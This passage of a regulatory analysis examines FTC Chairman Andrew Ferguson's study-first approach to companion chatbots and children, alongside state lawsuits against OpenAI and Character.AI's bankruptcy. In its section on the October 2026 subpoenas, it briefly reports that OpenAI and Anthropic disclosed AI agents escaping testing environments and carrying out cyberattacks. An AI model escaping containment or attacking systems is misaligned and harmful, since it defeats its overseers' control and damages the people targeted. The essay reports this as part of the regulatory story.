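In the FTC's press release, Ferguson said protecting children online was a top priority, as was "fostering innovation in critical sectors of our economy". He said it was important to consider how chatbots can affect children while making sure the United States remains a global leader in the industry. He added that the study would help the FTC understand how AI firms develop their products and what they do to protect children.

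Unlike Meador, Ferguson didn't mention enforcement. He also named two priorities without saying which should come first if they conflict. He came closer to answering that question three months earlier, at the workshop where Holyoak and Meador also spoke.

### What innovation is for

In his keynote on June 4, 2025, Ferguson argued that the purpose of innovation in a just society is to help ordinary families flourish, and that progress isn't an end in itself. If so, a company cannot excuse harm to children by pointing to innovation, because the harm defeats that purpose.

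Ferguson's remark that children's health is "not a bargaining chip" is a good argument against a product that does only harm. It is less useful for ChatGPT, which might explain algebra to thousands of children and give a dangerous answer to one. The families of all those children have a stake, so somebody still has to estimate the benefits and harms, and the legal test for unfairness requires comparing them. The remark therefore shows Ferguson's priorities, but the FTC could not use it as a legal standard.

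He also warned against regulating "too heavily and too broadly", and credited America's technological lead largely to lighter regulation than Europe's. He described parental control in more detail than any other remedy. He wanted Congress to let parents decide whether a child may have an account, and to let them see and erase the child's messages.

Ferguson mentioned chatbots only once in the speech, in a joke about Pokémon, so we can't be sure he would apply the same remedy to chatbots. Letting parents read a teenager's chats could alert them to a suicide plan, but it could also push the teenager to an app the parents don't know about.

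Ferguson's wish to understand AI before regulating it predates the 2025 orders. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, a response to an FTC report on social media, Ferguson (2024) wrote that neither AI's creators nor its would-be regulators "really understand it", and that comprehensive regulation at such an early stage would be foolish. He thought that, for now, the government should enforce existing laws against illegal conduct involving AI just as it would against any other illegal conduct.

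In the same statement, he doubted that data suggesting a user is under 13 gives a company the "actual knowledge" that can trigger COPPA. This matters more now that OpenAI predicts its users' ages, according to a company statement quoted in Condon's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. On Ferguson's reading, OpenAI might not need parental consent for a user it predicts is 11, especially if the child had entered an adult's birth date.

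### The complaint against Snap

On January 16, 2025, four days before President Trump took office, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) explains that the investigation began with a check on Snap's compliance with a 2014 settlement. The Commission said it had found reason to believe Snap was violating the law or was about to. It cited alleged "risks and harms to young users" but did not describe them, and it kept the complaint confidential.

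Ferguson, who was not yet chairman, had taken no part in what he called the "farcical" closed meeting that approved the referral. *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) argues that the complaint misinterpreted Section 5 and directly conflicted with the First Amendment. Ferguson said he could not publish a detailed analysis of a non-public complaint, but promised one if the Justice Department filed it. Outsiders can't tell whether he was right without the complaint or his full reasons.

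Eight months later, Ferguson voted to make Snap answer questions about its chatbot. The two positions are compatible because the complaint accused Snap of breaking the law, while the 6(b) order requires the company to report what it knows and does. Someone who thinks the complaint rests on a bad legal theory can still want to know how many 13-year-olds use My AI and how Snap tested it.

It is less clear what Ferguson would do with the answers. If he objects to punishing a company for what its chatbot says, more data about harmful replies won't change his mind. He could still support a case about false safety claims or the misuse of children's data, and his later comments suggest he would.

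### A report in 2027

In June 2026, Ferguson told MLex that the FTC had chosen the companies "very selectively" so that the study wouldn't last forever. He didn't want to publish a report on an industry that had changed substantially since the study began. He said a 6(b) study usually takes about five years, but he expected to release this one "sometime next year" (2027).

He also said the companies were cooperating and data was already arriving. He was speaking nine months after the FTC issued the orders, which had a 45-day deadline, so the agency had probably granted extensions or agreed to narrower questions.

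Two earlier studies each took less than five years. Ferguson's 2024 statement gives the dates of the social media study. AllSides' *FTC opens inquiry into Big Tech AI investments* (2024) covers the orders for the study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and the FTC (2025) announced the staff report from that study.

| Study | Companies | Orders | Report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
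| Social media and video streaming | 9 | December 2020 | September 2024 | About 3 years 9 months |
| AI partnerships | 5 | January 2024 | January 2025 | About 1 year |
| Companion chatbots | 7 | September 2025 | Expected in 2027 | 16 to 27 months, if on schedule |

Two studies are too few to establish how long one usually takes, but they show that a study need not take five years. The number of companies probably explains only part of the difference in how long they took. The partnerships study examined a small set of business deals, while the chatbot orders require years of usage data broken down by age. The FTC may also have hurried the partnerships report because the administration was about to change; it published the report three days before.

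The social media study shows why Ferguson worries about delay. By the time the report came out, Twitter had been sold and renamed. Ferguson voted to publish it because it added detail, but he conceded that much of it "was already widely known". He also criticized his colleagues for accusing companies under "novel, dubious theories" when they could have proposed better laws. A chatbot report written under his leadership will probably contain more facts and proposals than accusations.

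He told MLex that he hoped the findings would help Congress and state legislatures, whose debates relied mainly on anecdotes and high-profile incidents. Many legislators have acted before the report's release, so some states will be able to use it only to revise existing laws. By June 2026, according to MLex, lawmakers in more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven states had enacted rules on how chatbots interact with minors. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, though its members expected a hard fight to pass it.

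"I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," Ferguson said. He wants the FTC to learn how chatbots work, then determine what consumers expect of them, and only then bring cases using established theories of deception, unfairness and false advertising.

The FTC's other AI cases under Ferguson fit this description. It settled with Workado over allegedly false claims about software for detecting AI-written text, and finalized an order against DoNotPay over its advertised "robot lawyer". In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool people had used to produce fake reviews, because it thought the original complaint unduly burdened AI innovation. Ferguson had dissented from the original order as a commissioner.

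### States that sued first

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, three weeks before MLex published the interview. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to families as safe for teenagers while knowing that it was dangerous, and that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use it. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida wants civil penalties and an order stopping OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent.

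Florida sued only under state law, but the state's ban on deceptive and unfair practices closely resembles Section 5. Ferguson praised Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, for bringing the case, telling MLex, "I have respect for that." He then explained why federal regulators should understand a market before taking enforcement action.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. They sued in eight separate state courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, so Republican officials don't all share Ferguson's caution. The same article reports that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI.

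The eight states are following New Mexico's example. A jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, Meta knew otherwise. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. New Mexico won without waiting for a federal study of chatbots, although its case concerned social media.

The claims in the chatbot cases are still allegations. OpenAI says it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and in August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The company will likely argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis before using it.

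The states' demands also go well beyond protecting children. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). Eight judges could each impose different rules on the same product. That risk favors a single federal case, but it doesn't justify the FTC's delay in bringing one.

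### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Ferguson's fear that the industry would change before the report appeared has partly come true. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

Forty-two state attorneys general then objected to letting a buyer acquire Character.AI users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which a court must still approve. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

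Keeping children's chats out of the sale protects their privacy, but it could also make evidence harder to obtain, since the new owner won't have the records that matter most to the FTC's study. The effect on the study depends on how much Character.AI had already given the FTC, which neither has disclosed. If the company had answered in full, the FTC could still report how children used the best-known role-play app under its previous owner.

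OpenAI has also replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times since the FTC sent its orders, and ChatGPT for Teens didn't exist when the companies' answers were first due. Unless the FTC asks for updates, its report may describe safeguards that OpenAI has since strengthened or abandoned.

### Should the FTC wait?

The FTC has reasonable grounds for waiting to sue. A 6(b) study can compare seven companies and give legislators a picture of the industry, while a lawsuit produces evidence about one company, and a settlement may keep much of that evidence from the public. Suing early on a weak theory could also backfire. If a court held that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies to a child, every company in the market could cite the ruling. The states are already suing, so OpenAI faces legal pressure even while the FTC waits.

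But many children will use these products in the meantime. A child who was 13 when the FTC announced its orders will be at least 15 by the end of 2027. Delay can also reduce the penalties or refunds from a successful case, because a company that has gone bankrupt may have little money left. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* argues that other states can adapt Kentucky's claims to their own consumer-protection and privacy laws. If existing law is sufficient for the states, it is hard to see why the FTC needs to finish a market study before using similar law.

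Ferguson's own record supports this. In 2024 he wanted the government to enforce existing law against AI companies as it would against anyone else. The FTC's case against DoNotPay depended on what the company had promised and what its product could do, and a survey of the whole market for legal software would have added little. The same would be true of a case against a chatbot company that lied to parents about safety.

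Ferguson argues that the study will show what consumers expect, which will help the FTC judge whether companies' claims are false. This is plausible for a vague word like "safe", which parents might understand in different ways, but much less persuasive for a specific promise, such as a claim that a chatbot never discusses sex with minors. Waiting for the study therefore makes the most sense in unfairness cases about chatbots' replies and the least sense in cases of plain deception.

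### The October 2026 subpoenas

The FTC has since opened an investigation of AI companies that is separate from the chatbot study. It began in the summer of 2026, and the Commission confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, had each reported that AI agents escaped from testing environments and carried out cyberattacks.

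On October 14, the same day the eight states sued OpenAI, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to both companies. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

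These demands are part of an investigation that could lead to lawsuits, whereas the 6(b) orders are for a study. The investigation reportedly concerns dangerous behavior by advanced models, not children's relationships with companions. Anthropic was not among the seven companies that received the chatbot orders, and OpenAI is the only company publicly known to have received both a demand and an order. OpenAI's marketing and safety documents might contain evidence relevant to teenagers, but nothing public suggests that the chatbot study led to the investigation.

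Ferguson still does not advocate heavy regulation. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that, around the time the investigation became public, Ferguson accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors. He also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's task force on AI.

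The subpoenas don't contradict what Ferguson told MLex, because an investigation is not a lawsuit. But they show that the FTC can demand documents and testimony from particular AI companies without first publishing a study of the industry. It could do the same to a chatbot maker whose safety claims looked false.

### The Commission in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published its chatbot report or brought a case over companion chatbots since issuing the orders. In July it invited comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, but PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a dispute over political bias, not children's safety.

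The Commission's membership will also have changed by the time it receives the report. Holyoak has left, apparently leaving only Ferguson and Meador. If both vote, a majority requires them to agree, so Meador's greater readiness to enforce the law will matter only if he can persuade Ferguson.

President Trump has nominated Chris Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, to an open seat on the commission. *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Mufarrige would be the third Republican on the commission and was due before the Senate on December 1. The administration hopes to have its nominees confirmed before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Mufarrige's bureau is running the chatbot study, so if the Senate confirms him, he will vote on a report by staff he supervised.
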